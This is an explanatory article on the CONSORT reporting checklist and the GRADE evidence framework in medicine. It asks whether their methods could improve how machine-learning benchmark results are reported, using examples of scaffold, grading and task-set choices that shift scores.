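# CONSORT and GRADE in medicine, and whether their methods could transfer to machine-learning evaluation

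## Three questions about evidence in medicine and machine learning

CONSORT and GRADE are two tools that medical researchers use to handle evidence about treatments. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what the report of a randomised trial must contain. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a method for rating how certain a body of evidence is and, as a separate judgement, how strongly to recommend acting on it. The two are easy to confuse, since both have something to do with "quality". Three questions about any published result help to keep them apart:

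1. Can a reader tell from the report what the researchers did?
2. How far should the reader believe the result?
3. What should anyone do about it?

CONSORT covers only whether readers can tell what the researchers did. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) caution in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the current version, that it is not a tool for assessing quality and does not prescribe correct methods. A badly designed trial can satisfy every item if its authors report the design accurately. GRADE covers how much to believe the evidence and what to do in response. Its users judge these separately because strong evidence can leave a choice open and weak evidence is sometimes enough to act on.

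Machine learning has a similar problem. Developers publish benchmark scores, and buyers, researchers and governments read them as statements about what a system can do. The comparison with medicine has come up now because Oh (2026), in *Position*, argued that claims to be "state of the art" often go further than the scores justify, and named CONSORT and GRADE as models for benchmark reporting.

### How medicine tests a treatment

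In a randomised trial, investigators assign each participant by chance either to a treatment or to an alternative, such as a placebo or usual care, and then compare the groups' outcomes. Assignment is random only if each participant has a known probability of getting each treatment and nobody can predict which it will be. Alternating patients, or sorting them by hospital number or date of birth, does not count.

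The main purpose of random assignment is to stop people from choosing who gets which treatment. If doctors decide who gets a new drug, they may give it to the healthier patients, and the drug will look better than it is. Random assignment tends to balance the groups on everything that affects the outcome, including things nobody has thought to measure. It also lets statisticians work out how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they observe.

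Allocation concealment means keeping the next assignment from whoever enrols participants until the assignment happens. Without it, a nurse who knows that the next patient will get the placebo could hold back a very sick patient until a drug slot comes up, and the groups would no longer be comparable even though the allocation list was random. Trial teams conceal assignments with a central telephone or computer service, or with numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes. One team that Hopewell and colleagues quote put aluminium foil inside the envelopes so that nobody could read them against a bright light, and filmed them so that a second researcher could check the seals. These precautions seem worthwhile, because trials with inadequate or unclear concealment have yielded larger estimates of treatment effects than trials with adequate concealment.

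Blinding protects a trial after assignment by withholding the identity of the treatment from people whose knowledge could affect the result, such as the participants, the staff who care for them, the people who assess outcomes and the analysts. A patient who knows that she has the new drug may report less pain, and a doctor who knows may look harder for improvement. This knowledge matters a good deal when the outcome is pain, but very little when it is death from any cause. Benjamin Franklin, who is often credited with inventing blinding, blindfolded people so that they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism, and so exposed it as a sham. Investigators can always conceal allocation, but they cannot always blind, since a surgeon knows which operation she performed. Medical researchers say that a result is at risk of bias when flaws in design, conduct or analysis could have pushed it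 away from the truth.

Even an unbiased result can mislead if a paper reports only the relative effect. The relative risk is the treated group's risk divided by the comparison group's, and the absolute risk reduction is the comparison group's risk minus the treated group's. In an invented example, 2 in 100 people have a stroke without a drug and 1 in 100 have one with it. The relative risk is 0.5, and the drug "halves the risk of stroke". The absolute reduction is one percentage point, so doctors must treat 100 people to prevent one stroke. If the figures were 20 in 100 and 10 in 100 for higher-risk patients, the relative risk would still be 0.5, but treating ten people would prevent one stroke. A serious side effect in 3 of every 100 treated people could easily outweigh the benefit for the lower-risk patients but not for the higher-risk ones. The CONSORT checklist therefore includes both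 the relative and the absolute figure for any yes-or-no outcome.

One trial rarely settles a question, so medicine also uses systematic reviews and clinical guidelines. In a systematic review, the reviewers fix their search and selection rules beforehand, collect every study that meets them, assess each one for risk of bias and, where the studies are similar enough, combine their results statistically. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, an analysis of a suite of national guidelines, defines clinical guidelines as systematically developed statements that help professionals and patients decide on appropriate care in specific circumstances. Each recommendation in a guideline usually has one rating for its strength and another for the certainty of the evidence behind it. In a World Health Organization guideline on blood-pressure drugs, summarised in *Hypertension Pharmacological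 Treatment in Adults*, the panel rated the certainty of the evidence on GRADE's scale and called a recommendation "strong" only when it was confident that the benefits would outweigh the harms.

The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* calls systematic reviews "essential, but not sufficient" for decisions, and gives the example of new blood thinners for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. A panel writing a guideline on these drugs has to agree on which outcomes matter, how good the evidence is for each, and whether the drugs do more good than harm. It may also have to consider whether the money would do more good elsewhere, which trials of blood thinners can't show. It must then choose between advising that all such patients should definitely have the drug and advising that they probably should, which leaves room for some to go without.

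### From a set of tasks to a published score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI models. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. To run it, an evaluator puts each question in a prompt, sends the prompt to the model, extracts an answer from the response, and compares that answer with the key. The score is the percentage of correct answers. Developers publish these scores on the web page that announces a new model, and usually give a fuller account in a system card, the document that reports their evaluations of the model at release.

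Even a simple run like this leaves many choices to the evaluator. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compares four public code libraries for GPQA-Diamond. Each library worded the prompt differently, and the default "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the model's output, varied from 0.0 to 1.0. When Epoch changed the prompt and temperature for one model, the average scores ranged only from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for so few questions. Other choices have affected scores far more, and a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell what the evaluator chose.

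The name of a model does not fully identify what the evaluator tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, gives each score as the maximum at any level of "effort", roughly how much reasoning the model does before answering. OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through its programming interface, and the page notes that the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. Scores for open models, which many companies host, can also depend on the host. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, and in its test of hosts it scored errors as wrong answers.

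The surrounding software matters even more for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. This software, called a scaffold or harness, gives the model tools, such as the ability to run code, feeds the results back and controls when the run stops. Scores on the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, where a model has to change real software and automated tests check whether the change works, vary with the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, its developer's own coding tool. On SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 tasks, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

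Evaluators also choose how many attempts to allow. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out a program's logic without its source code. Either score is legitimate, provided the reader knows how many attempts the model had.

The most surprising effects come from grading. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the same set of model answers scored from 54.59% to 90.37% under three rules for extracting the final answer from the text. An evaluator can also score a multiple-choice test by the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, instead of by its written answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares the two methods on RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probabilities and 45.7% by written answers, while Qwen3.6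 scored 59.2% and 85.9% respectively, so the scoring method determines which model ranks higher. Some benchmarks use a language model as the grader. On a health benchmark, OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade answers from competing Claude models.

Finally, the evaluator may not run every task. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks would have scored about 67% on the full set if it had failed all the missing ones, and about 71% if it had solved them. This effect is modest, but rival models can differ by only two or three points.

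Some developers disclose a fair amount of this, and several of the choices above are public because OpenAI described them in footnotes. But evaluators have no settled list to follow. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

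### Where full reporting leaves doubt

Complete reporting does not make a result believable. Hopewell and colleagues cite a trial in which blinding is impossible, a comparison of the pain of having blood taken from the ear and from the thumb. Participants can feel where the needle goes in, and only they can say how much it hurts, so those who expect the thumb to hurt more may shift the result without meaning to.

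Suppose the investigators reported such a trial perfectly, describing the random sequence, the sealed envelopes and what happened to every participant, and stating plainly that they could not blind anyone to the site. A reader would know exactly what they had done but would still have good reason to doubt the size of the difference. The clinic's decision is a separate question. If the trial found the ear less painful, and both sites gave a usable sample at the same cost, a clinic could reasonably offer the ear on this rather weak evidence, because a mistake would do hardly any harm.

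Software offers a comparable case. A score on SWE-bench Verified is clearly defined as the share of problems for which the model's code passed the tests, and an evaluator can document every step behind it. But a company that buys a coding agent wants code that its engineers will accept, which the score does not measure. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study by the evaluation group METR of 296 AI-written changes. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, reviewed the changes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. The maintainers came from three of the projects in the benchmark. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score and scaled the AI results accordingly.

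After that adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still not have gone into the project. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the automated score. They rejected some changes over style, but others because the code broke something else or failed to fix the problem. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would revise after feedback. For these reasons, METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and it still regards benchmarks as useful for comparing them. But the study does undermine reading a score of 60% as "resolves 60% of real issues".

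Newer models have not closed this kind of gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. The tasks came from one research organisation, so the result is weaker evidence for a buyer in another trade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives more general explanations for such gaps: benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to the test. Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it sets out to measure.

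The tasks themselves can also be faulty, and detailed reporting of prompts and attempts would not reveal this. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some of the tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but later withdrew the recommendation.

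Whether the company should buy the coding agent also depends on facts about the company. If its engineers review every change, it may gain from an agent whose work they reject half the time, but only if rejecting a bad change takes much less time than writing a good one. If it plans to accept the code unread, the same evidence is a reason to hold off.

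## What CONSORT asks a trial report to contain

In the early 1990s, a reader of a published trial often could not tell how the investigators had assigned patients to treatments. Kenneth Schulz, the statistician Douglas Altman and two colleagues checked 206 trial reports from obstetrics and gynaecology journals, a study they recall in a history for the James Lind Library. Of these reports, 48% described no mechanism of assignment and only 23% described an adequate one. Altman wrote in 1996 that "readers should not have to infer what was probably done."

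### From two proposals to thirty items

Two groups tried separately to fix this. David Moher organised a meeting that led in 1994 to a proposal called SORT (Standardized Reporting of Trials). Schulz brought to the meeting unpublished evidence that trials with poorly concealed allocation gave inflated results. The other group, the Asilomar working group, drew up a checklist. SORT prescribed a rigid format for the article, which failed when an editor and some authors tried it. Moher and Drummond Rennie, who had written an editorial in the journal *JAMA* about Schulz's evidence, then organised the first CONSORT statement, which appeared in 1996. Unlike SORT, CONSORT lets authors put the required information wherever the journal's style allows.

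The CONSORT Group revised the list in 2001, when it also published the first explanatory paper, and again in 2010, when the list had 25 items. Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010), in *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, call the second revision evolutionary. The 2010 list split some items that had combined separate requirements. The 2001 list, for example, had put the patients' eligibility and the trial's locations into a single item, so an author who had reported only the eligibility rules could still enter a page number for it. The group also removed the phrase "intention to treat", which authors widely misused, and instead asked how many people each analysis included and whether the analysis kept them in their original groups. It added items on registration, the protocol and funding.

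The current version has 30 items and a diagram of what happened to the participants. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, count seven additions:

- where others can get the data and the statistical code
- the authors' conflicts of interest
- how patients or the public took part in the design, conduct or reporting
- which hospitals and staff were eligible to deliver the treatment
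- how the investigators defined and assessed harms
- whom each analysis included, and how the analysts handled missing data
- how staff actually delivered the treatment, and what other care the patients received

The group merged the item on generalisability into the item on limitations. It also added material from three CONSORT extensions (on harms, outcomes and non-drug treatments) and from TIDieR, a template for describing treatments. It placed registration, the protocol, data sharing and funding together under the heading "open science".

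The core list is mainly for the most common kind of trial, in which each participant goes into one of two groups and stays there. Extensions add items for other designs, such as trials that randomise whole clinics, and for particular treatments, including AI systems. Some are very specialised. *Reporting of dog-assisted intervention trials* started from the 2010 list, and its developers found they did not have to change any items when the 2025 version came out, because the core concepts were much the same.

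### How the group chooses the items

The group intends the list as a minimum, and it leaves out some things that matter. The 2010 list omitted ethics board approval, which is fundamental to a trial, because funders and journals already enforced it. It also omitted on-site monitoring, because there was neither good evidence nor agreement that reporting it would help.

For the 2025 revision, the group began with a scoping review (a broad search for published comments on the 2010 list) and built a database of research on trial reporting and bias. It used these, along with advice from the people who had led the extensions, to draw up possible changes. It then ran a Delphi process, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and receive feedback between them. In the first round, 317 people rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with including each item. The second round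 had 303 participants and the third 290.

Thirty invited experts discussed the results at a two-day online meeting in March 2023. Where they disagreed, they voted in anonymous polls, which were advisory and had no preset threshold for consensus. The executive group worked out the wording at a meeting in Oxford, sent the draft to the experts, and revised it in response to their comments.

This leaves much to judgement. Of the Delphi participants, 198 were statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists and only 17 were patient representatives, so the survey mostly recorded what specialists thought readers needed. The update was also slow. The executive group formed in January 2020, when the CONSORT team merged with the team behind SPIRIT, the matching checklist for trial protocols, and the new statement came out in April 2025.

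The explanatory paper is as important as the checklist. For each item, it gives at least one published example of good reporting, the reason for including the item, and references to the evidence. Without it, an author might not know what to write for "allocation concealment mechanism".

### Assigning patients without foreknowledge

Authors following CONSORT state who produced the random list of assignments and how, for example with a computer's random number generator. They also report any restriction on the randomness, such as the blocks many investigators use to keep the groups about the same size. In a block of four, two patients get the drug and two get the placebo, in random order. But if a doctor in an unblinded trial knows the block size and has seen the first two patients in a block get the drug, she knows that the next two will get the placebo. Large blocks, or blocks whose size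 varies at random, make assignments much harder to predict. Hopewell and colleagues cite a study of 179 unblinded trials in which subversion of the assignment was more common with small blocks.

Even a perfectly random list needs allocation concealment. The British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948, already kept its assignments in sealed envelopes, according to *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials*. Authors who mentioned concealment often said only that they had done it, so in 2010 the CONSORT group added the word "mechanism" to the item, and authors now describe the steps they took. A separate item covers whether the staff who enrolled and assigned patients had access to the list, since they could use it to look up the next assignment without tampering with an envelope.

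The main evidence for these items came from comparing trials that concealed the assignments with trials that did not. In 1983, Thomas Chalmers and colleagues found larger effects in heart attack trials where doctors could foresee the assignment. But the drugs themselves might have explained the difference, because most of the beta-blocker trials were well concealed and most of the trials of anti-clotting drugs were not. In *Empirical evidence of bias*, Schulz and colleagues (1995) avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same treatment. They took 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses (statistical combinations of trials on one question) in a database on pregnancy and childbirth, and adjusted for other aspects of quality, including blinding.

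They measured effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not, and the odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the comparison group's. Inadequately concealed trials exaggerated the odds ratio by 41% compared with adequately concealed ones. Suppose half of untreated patients have a bad outcome and an adequately concealed trial finds an odds ratio of 0.80, which means about 44% of treated patients have one. A 41% exaggeration would lower the ratio to 0.47, making it look as though only 32% of treated patients had a bad outcome.

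The result more relevant to a reporting checklist concerns trials whose reports left the concealment unclear. These exaggerated the odds ratio by 30% according to the paper's abstract, or 33% according to the history in the James Lind Library. Their results tended to be nearly as inflated as those of trials with a known fault. However, researchers who looked up the protocols of such trials found that some investigators had concealed the assignments properly but not reported it.

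Later estimates of the effect are much smaller. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a systematic review, combines seven studies of this kind and puts the average exaggeration from inadequate or unclear concealment at 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 16%. In the example above, an exaggeration of that size would lower the share of treated patients with a bad outcome only from 44% to about 42%. The average exaggeration was 20% for subjective outcomes such as pain, but there was little sign of any for deaths or other objective outcomes. For poor generation of the random sequence, the review estimates an exaggeration of 7%, and Savovic, Turner and colleagues (2015), in *A new large-scale meta-epidemiological study on bias in randomized trials*, found 9% across 2,815 trials.

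*Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, which covers research up to August 2020, reports that the association with concealment was statistically significant in 11 of 18 studies of yes-or-no outcomes, but in only one of six studies of outcomes measured on a scale.

The result for deaths does not quite fit the usual explanation. If doctors steer sicker patients away from the drug, this should distort every outcome, including death. The estimates for deaths are imprecise and do not rule out a moderate bias. It also seems possible that some of the 41% came from other faults that tend to accompany careless concealment. The case for reporting concealment is still good, since it takes a sentence or two and the bias may be large in a particular trial. The 41% figure is not suitable as a general correction factor.

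### Who knew, and what they were looking for

Authors often describe a trial simply as "double blind". When researchers surveyed authors about 200 such trials, they found 18 different combinations of people who were unaware of the treatment. About one trial in five had not blinded the participants, the healthcare providers or the data collectors. Authors following CONSORT therefore name each group they blinded and explain how, including whether the placebo looked and tasted like the drug.

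Some of the most direct evidence for blinding comes from trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same outcome. Both assess the same trial, so differences between trials cannot explain a disagreement. In one study in the systematic review, unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio for subjective outcomes by 36% on average, although the confidence interval ran from 4% to 57%.

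The 2001 list also covered how investigators had tested whether blinding worked, usually by asking patients which treatment they thought they had received. The group removed this item in 2010. A patient who has recovered may infer from her recovery that she had the drug, so a correct guess does not show that the blinding failed.

A trial report can also mislead if the investigators measure many outcomes and report whichever came out best. If a treatment does nothing and they test 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Under CONSORT, authors therefore report which outcome they chose as primary before the trial began, and define it more fully than "depression". In an example from Hopewell and colleagues, the outcome is the share of participants whose total score on a particular rating scale had fallen by at least half after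 eight weeks. Each part of this definition removes a choice. The investigators also measured the score at two, four and six weeks, so without a stated time point they could have reported whichever looked best.

The items on registration and the protocol let a reader check whether a trial's outcomes differ from those planned. A comparison of 102 trials with their protocols found that 62% had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome. A second comparison, of 48 trials with Canadian public funding, found that 40% had done so. None of the 150 reports mentioned the changes.

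Some changes are reasonable, which is why authors should explain them rather than hide them. The committee running one trial planned to count only deaths, but added a second primary outcome that also included hospital admissions because fewer people were dying than expected. The monitoring board had noticed this in an analysis that did not reveal the treatments, so it is hard to see how the change could have favoured the drug. A change made after seeing the results by treatment group would be much more worrying.

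Analyzing the data repeatedly during a trial causes a similar problem. Without adjustment, five interim analyses at the 5% threshold raise the chance of a false positive to about 19%. Investigators who stop as soon as a treatment appears to work may also overestimate its effect, because the results may look unusually good at that point by chance. In 143 trials that stopped early for benefit, the median relative risk was 0.47, a very large effect, and the trials with the fewest events tended to have the largest effects. Authors should therefore report any interim analyses, the rules for stopping, and why the trial ended.

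### Following every participant to the end

The flow diagram shows how many people the investigators assessed, how many they randomised, and then, for each group, how many received the assigned treatment, completed follow-up and entered the main analysis. Authors give reasons for the losses at each stage. An invented trial shows why this matters. Investigators randomise 100 patients to a treatment and 100 to a control. Many patients in the treatment group drop out, perhaps because of side effects or because they are not improving.

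| | Treatment | Control |
|---|---:|---:|
| Randomised | 100 | 100 |
| Left the trial | 25 | 5 |
| Completed the trial | 75 | 95 |
| Recovered among completers | 45 | 48 |
| Recovery rate among completers | 60% | 50.5% |
| Recovery rate among all randomised, with leavers as not recovered | 45% | 48% |

The treatment looks better by 9.5 percentage points among participants who completed the trial, but worse by 3 points among everyone randomised. A report that gave only the first comparison would contain no false numbers, but readers would not know that the direction of the result depended on 30 missing people.

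Comparing only the patients who completed the trial is unreliable because it undoes the randomisation. Random assignment made the original groups similar, but patients then decided whether to stay. If the sickest patients left the treatment arm, the 75 who remained were healthier than the 95 in the control arm even before treatment began. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by counting every participant in their randomly assigned group, whether or not they took the treatment.

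But this kind of analysis needs an outcome for everyone, and counting the people who left as not recovered is an assumption. If four of the 25 people who left the treatment arm had recovered, and none of the five who left the control arm had, the treatment would be ahead again, by 49% to 48%. Using the completers' rates of 60% and 50.5% for the whole groups assumes instead that people who left recovered as often as those who stayed in the same arm.

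Authors should therefore report how they handled missing outcomes, and preferably whether other methods would change the result. In one trial that Hopewell and colleagues quote, the investigators assumed that everyone who dropped out had gone back to smoking, then repeated the analysis using two different approaches. The flow diagram also separates patients who stopped treatment from those lost to follow-up, because investigators do not need to guess the outcome of a patient who stops taking a drug but still comes to the final appointment.

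The average effect of dropouts is less clear than the example might suggest. *Empirical evidence of bias* found no exaggeration of effects in trials that had excluded participants after randomisation, perhaps because many reports did not disclose their exclusions. Of two later studies of dropout, one found that it exaggerated effects by 20% and the other found no clear effect. Dropouts can still bias individual trials when the average shows no clear effect, because they can push a result in either direction depending on who leaves, and opposite biases would cancel out in the average.

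### Effects, harms and delivery

The two percentage-point differences in the invented trial are hard to interpret without confidence intervals, which give roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data. The 95% interval runs from about 5 points worse on the treatment to 24 points better for completers, and from about 17 points worse to 11 points better for everyone randomised. So a trial of this size could not have settled whether the treatment helps, even if nobody had dropped out.

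A trial with over 1,300 participants in each group compared early and delayed treatment. Death or dependence on oxygen occurred in 31.9% of the early group and 38.2% of the delayed group, a difference of 6.3 percentage points with an interval from 2.7 to 9.9. Authors following CONSORT give the interval for the difference between the groups, because a separate interval for each group does not directly show how uncertain the comparison is. They should also avoid the common mistake of reading a result that is not statistically significant as proof that two treatments are equally good.

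Harms need their own items because the number that investigators find depends on how they look. If they ask every patient about dizziness at every visit, they will probably record more of it than if they wait for patients to mention it. In a review of 184 drug trials from four leading journals, 28% of the reports gave no details of how investigators had collected data on harms. Authors should now describe the method and report all harms in each group. Hopewell and colleagues strongly discourage reporting only the harms that pass some threshold, such as a minimum frequency. Selective reporting can hide important harms. Researchers who reanalysed individual participants' data from six trials of the drug gabapentin found some that the published reports had not disclosed.

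The new item on delivery covers how the treatment patients received differed from the one in the protocol. In one trial of drugs to prevent blood clots, 79.3% of one group followed the assigned regimen, compared with 95.2% of the other. A reader who knew only the planned regimens could easily misread the result. Such information is often missing; of 102 trials of weight-loss surgery, only 14% reported how the surgeons actually performed the operation. Care other than the trial treatment also matters, especially in unblinded trials, where doctors might give patients in the control group extra treatment to compensate.

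### Why the checklist is not a score

Because CONSORT sets no standard for how to run a trial, Schulz and colleagues warn in the 2010 statement against using the checklist to construct a "quality score". Such a score would give a trial that reported assigning patients by date of birth as much credit for describing its method as one that reported using a secure central service. Points for a complete title and abstract could also offset a failure to report allocation concealment.

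The CONSORT group hopes that its reporting requirements will indirectly improve how trials are conducted. Investigators who know they must disclose how they assigned patients have a reason to do it properly, and reading the checklist before a trial begins may remind them of a step they would otherwise overlook. But the disclosure requirement can also encourage some authors to write what the checklist calls for instead of what they did. The report alone may not reveal this, so the 2010 statement advises editors and reviewers to compare the report with the protocol, the trial register and drug regulators' websites.

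## How CONSORT was adopted and whether reports improved

The CONSORT Group cannot make anyone use its checklist, so it has relied on journal editors to pass its requirements on to authors. Journals have more leverage because researchers need to publish. By 2012, over 600 journals had endorsed CONSORT, according to *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012). The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors whose recommendations many other journals follow, had also endorsed it.

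The EQUATOR Network, whose members include methodologists, clinicians and editors, promotes reporting guidelines of all kinds and keeps an online library of them. In *Better Reporting of Scientific Studies*, the editors of *PLOS Medicine* urge authors, reviewers and other editors to use it. The library is useful partly because researchers have written hundreds of guidelines since CONSORT, and authors often struggle to find the right one for their study.

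### Endorsing, requiring and checking

A journal endorses CONSORT by stating its support, usually in its "Instructions to Authors", the web page on how to prepare a manuscript. It may also require authors to follow the checklist, or to submit a completed copy showing where each item appears. Even then, the journal may not check the manuscript against the list. Researchers can count endorsements and requirements from journals' websites, but they know much less about checking because journals do it internally.

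For *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, Shamseer, Hopewell and colleagues (2016) read the author instructions of leading journals in general medicine and 33 specialties, and compared their findings with those of two earlier surveys.

| | 2003 | 2007 | 2014 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Journals surveyed | 166 | 165 | 168 |
| Mentioned CONSORT | 36 | 62 | 106 |
| Required authors to use it | 8 | 23 | 44 |
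| Required a completed checklist | not collected | 17 | 38 |
| Mentioned trial registration | not collected | 61 | 106 |
| Required trial registration | not collected | 44 | 78 |

Endorsement almost tripled in 11 years, but in 2014 fewer than a quarter of these journals required a completed checklist. Eleven journals still cited the 2001 statement, which the group had replaced four years earlier, and two cited the 1996 original. None mentioned the explanatory papers, although most linked to the CONSORT website, where authors could find the current documents. Policies also varied within a single publisher. Of the Elsevier journals in the survey, 28 endorsed CONSORT and 15 did not.

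Journals did not consistently ask reviewers to do the checking either. *Are Peer Reviewers Encouraged to Use Reporting Guidelines?* surveyed 116 health journals. Of the 41 sets of reviewer instructions it examined, only 46% mentioned reporting guidelines. Even at *BMJ Open*, which requires a completed checklist with every trial report, editors sometimes sent manuscripts to reviewers without one. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) noticed this while preparing *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*.

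### The registration rule

In 2005, the ICMJE's member journals began requiring investigators to enter a trial in a public register before enrolling the first patient, as a condition of publication. Editors can enforce this rule more easily than a reporting checklist, because they can look up a registration number in a minute or two. Authors can add a missing description of the randomisation during revision, but by then it is too late to register the trial before enrolment.

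Vinkers, Lamberink and colleagues (2021), in *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials*, used software to search the full text of trial reports for registration numbers. They found one in 0.37% of reports from 1990 to 1995 and in 46.7% from 2010 to 2018. The first figure means little because few public registers existed in the early 1990s, but the second is lower than one might expect so long after the rule. In journals with an impact factor above 10 (roughly, those whose articles are cited most often), 73% of reports had a number. The ICMJE could bind only its own members, and fewer than half of the leading journals required registration in 2014, as the table shows.

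### Comparing journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that do not

The largest body of evidence on endorsement comes from a systematic review for Cochrane, an organisation that produces reviews of health research. The full version, *Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012), covers 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials. Turner and colleagues compared reports in endorsing journals with reports in other journals on 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four more detailed items on blinding, and a total score. Reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of these outcomes, and five of the differences were statistically significant.

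The largest difference was for allocation concealment, which authors described adequately in 45% of trials in endorsing journals and 22% in other journals. The combined ratio was 1.81 (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61), which is lower than 45 divided by 22 because the reviewers calculated a ratio within each evaluation before combining them. Even in endorsing journals, more than half of the trials lacked an adequate description.

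Authors in endorsing journals were also about 60% more likely to explain how they chose the sample size and how they generated the random sequence. The other two significant differences were in the total score and in how well the introduction explained the reason for the trial. The difference for introductions was only 7%, and it was no longer significant when the reviewers excluded evaluations with a looser definition of endorsement. Descriptions of the treatments were equally complete in both groups.

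The 27 outcomes are not independent, so the count of 25 is less impressive than it looks. Many used data from the same trials, and the total score is calculated from the other items. A journal with careful editors would tend to do well on most of the items whether or not it had endorsed CONSORT.

The main weakness of the evidence is that none of the evaluations randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT. Journals chose whether to endorse it, and those that did may have had better editors, stricter reviewers or more experienced authors from the start. In Shamseer and colleagues' survey, 86% of journals that mentioned CONSORT also mentioned trial registration, compared with 24% of the rest. A difference in reporting between these groups could come from either policy, or from whatever led the journals to adopt both. Only four of the 53 publications in the Cochrane review reported any adjustment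 for such confounding factors.

Some evaluations compared the same journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT. The share of trials that fully reported how many participants each analysis included rose from 38% to 76%. But time confounds this comparison, since authors may have been learning to write better reports anyway. Reporting was also slightly less complete after endorsement on several items, and for many items the data came from very few evaluations.

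The review could understate the effect of a serious policy. It counted a journal as an endorser whether it demanded a checklist or only published a supportive editorial, so the average includes many journals that did very little. Some evaluations may also have classed a journal as an endorser before it had adopted the policy, which would shrink the difference. The review could also be biased in CONSORT's favour, because three of its authors, Altman, Moher and Schulz, were the executive of the CONSORT Group, as they disclose. The evidence for other reporting guidelines is weaker still. A systematic review of nine of them, summarised in *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research*, was inconclusive about whether endorsement improved reports.

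### How reports changed over three decades

Reports of trials have become more complete. Dechartres, Trinquart and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of poor reporting and inadequate methods over time*, analysed the risk-of-bias judgements that Cochrane reviewers had already made for 20,920 trials. Reviewers rate the risk as "unclear" when the report does not give enough information to decide, so the share of unclear ratings is a rough measure of poor reporting. They rate it as "high" when they can tell what the investigators did and consider it inadequate.

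Between 1986–1990 and 2011–2014, unclear ratings fell from 69.1% to 31.2% for the random sequence and from 70.1% to 44.6% for allocation concealment. They fell in all types of journal, though the decline seemed steeper in those with high impact factors. This makes the before-and-after comparisons in the Cochrane review harder to interpret, because a journal that endorsed CONSORT in the middle of this period would probably have improved somewhat without endorsing it.

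It is less certain whether investigators also ran better trials. Among trials with a clear rating, the share with inadequate concealment fell from 32.7% to 11.6%, but the mix of trials in that group had also changed. If the investigators who began to describe their concealment were mostly those who had always done it properly, the share would fall even if nobody changed how they ran a trial. Among all trials, the share rated as inadequate fell only from 9.8% to 6.4%. This comparison can understate any improvement in conduct, because better reporting exposes faults that used to count as unclear.

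The method has other limits. Some reviewers write to a trial's authors for missing details, which turns an unclear rating into a clear one even though the report hasn't improved. Reviewers can also disagree. Dechartres and colleagues compared ratings of the same trial in different reviews and found that they matched in 83% of cases for the random sequence and 75% for concealment. The trend is too large to be explained by this much disagreement, especially as there was no sign that the disagreement varied with time.

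Vinkers and colleagues found a smaller improvement in their much larger sample. They rated each report with RobotReviewer, a machine-learning tool. The share rated at high or unclear risk from poor concealment fell from 62.8% in 1990–1995 to 50.9% in 2010–2018. The tool's ratings for concealment matched those of human reviewers only about 71% of the time. It also combined high and unclear ratings, so the fall could reflect better reporting, better methods or both. When the CONSORT Group published its 2025 statement, Hopewell and colleagues still described trial reporting as inadequate.

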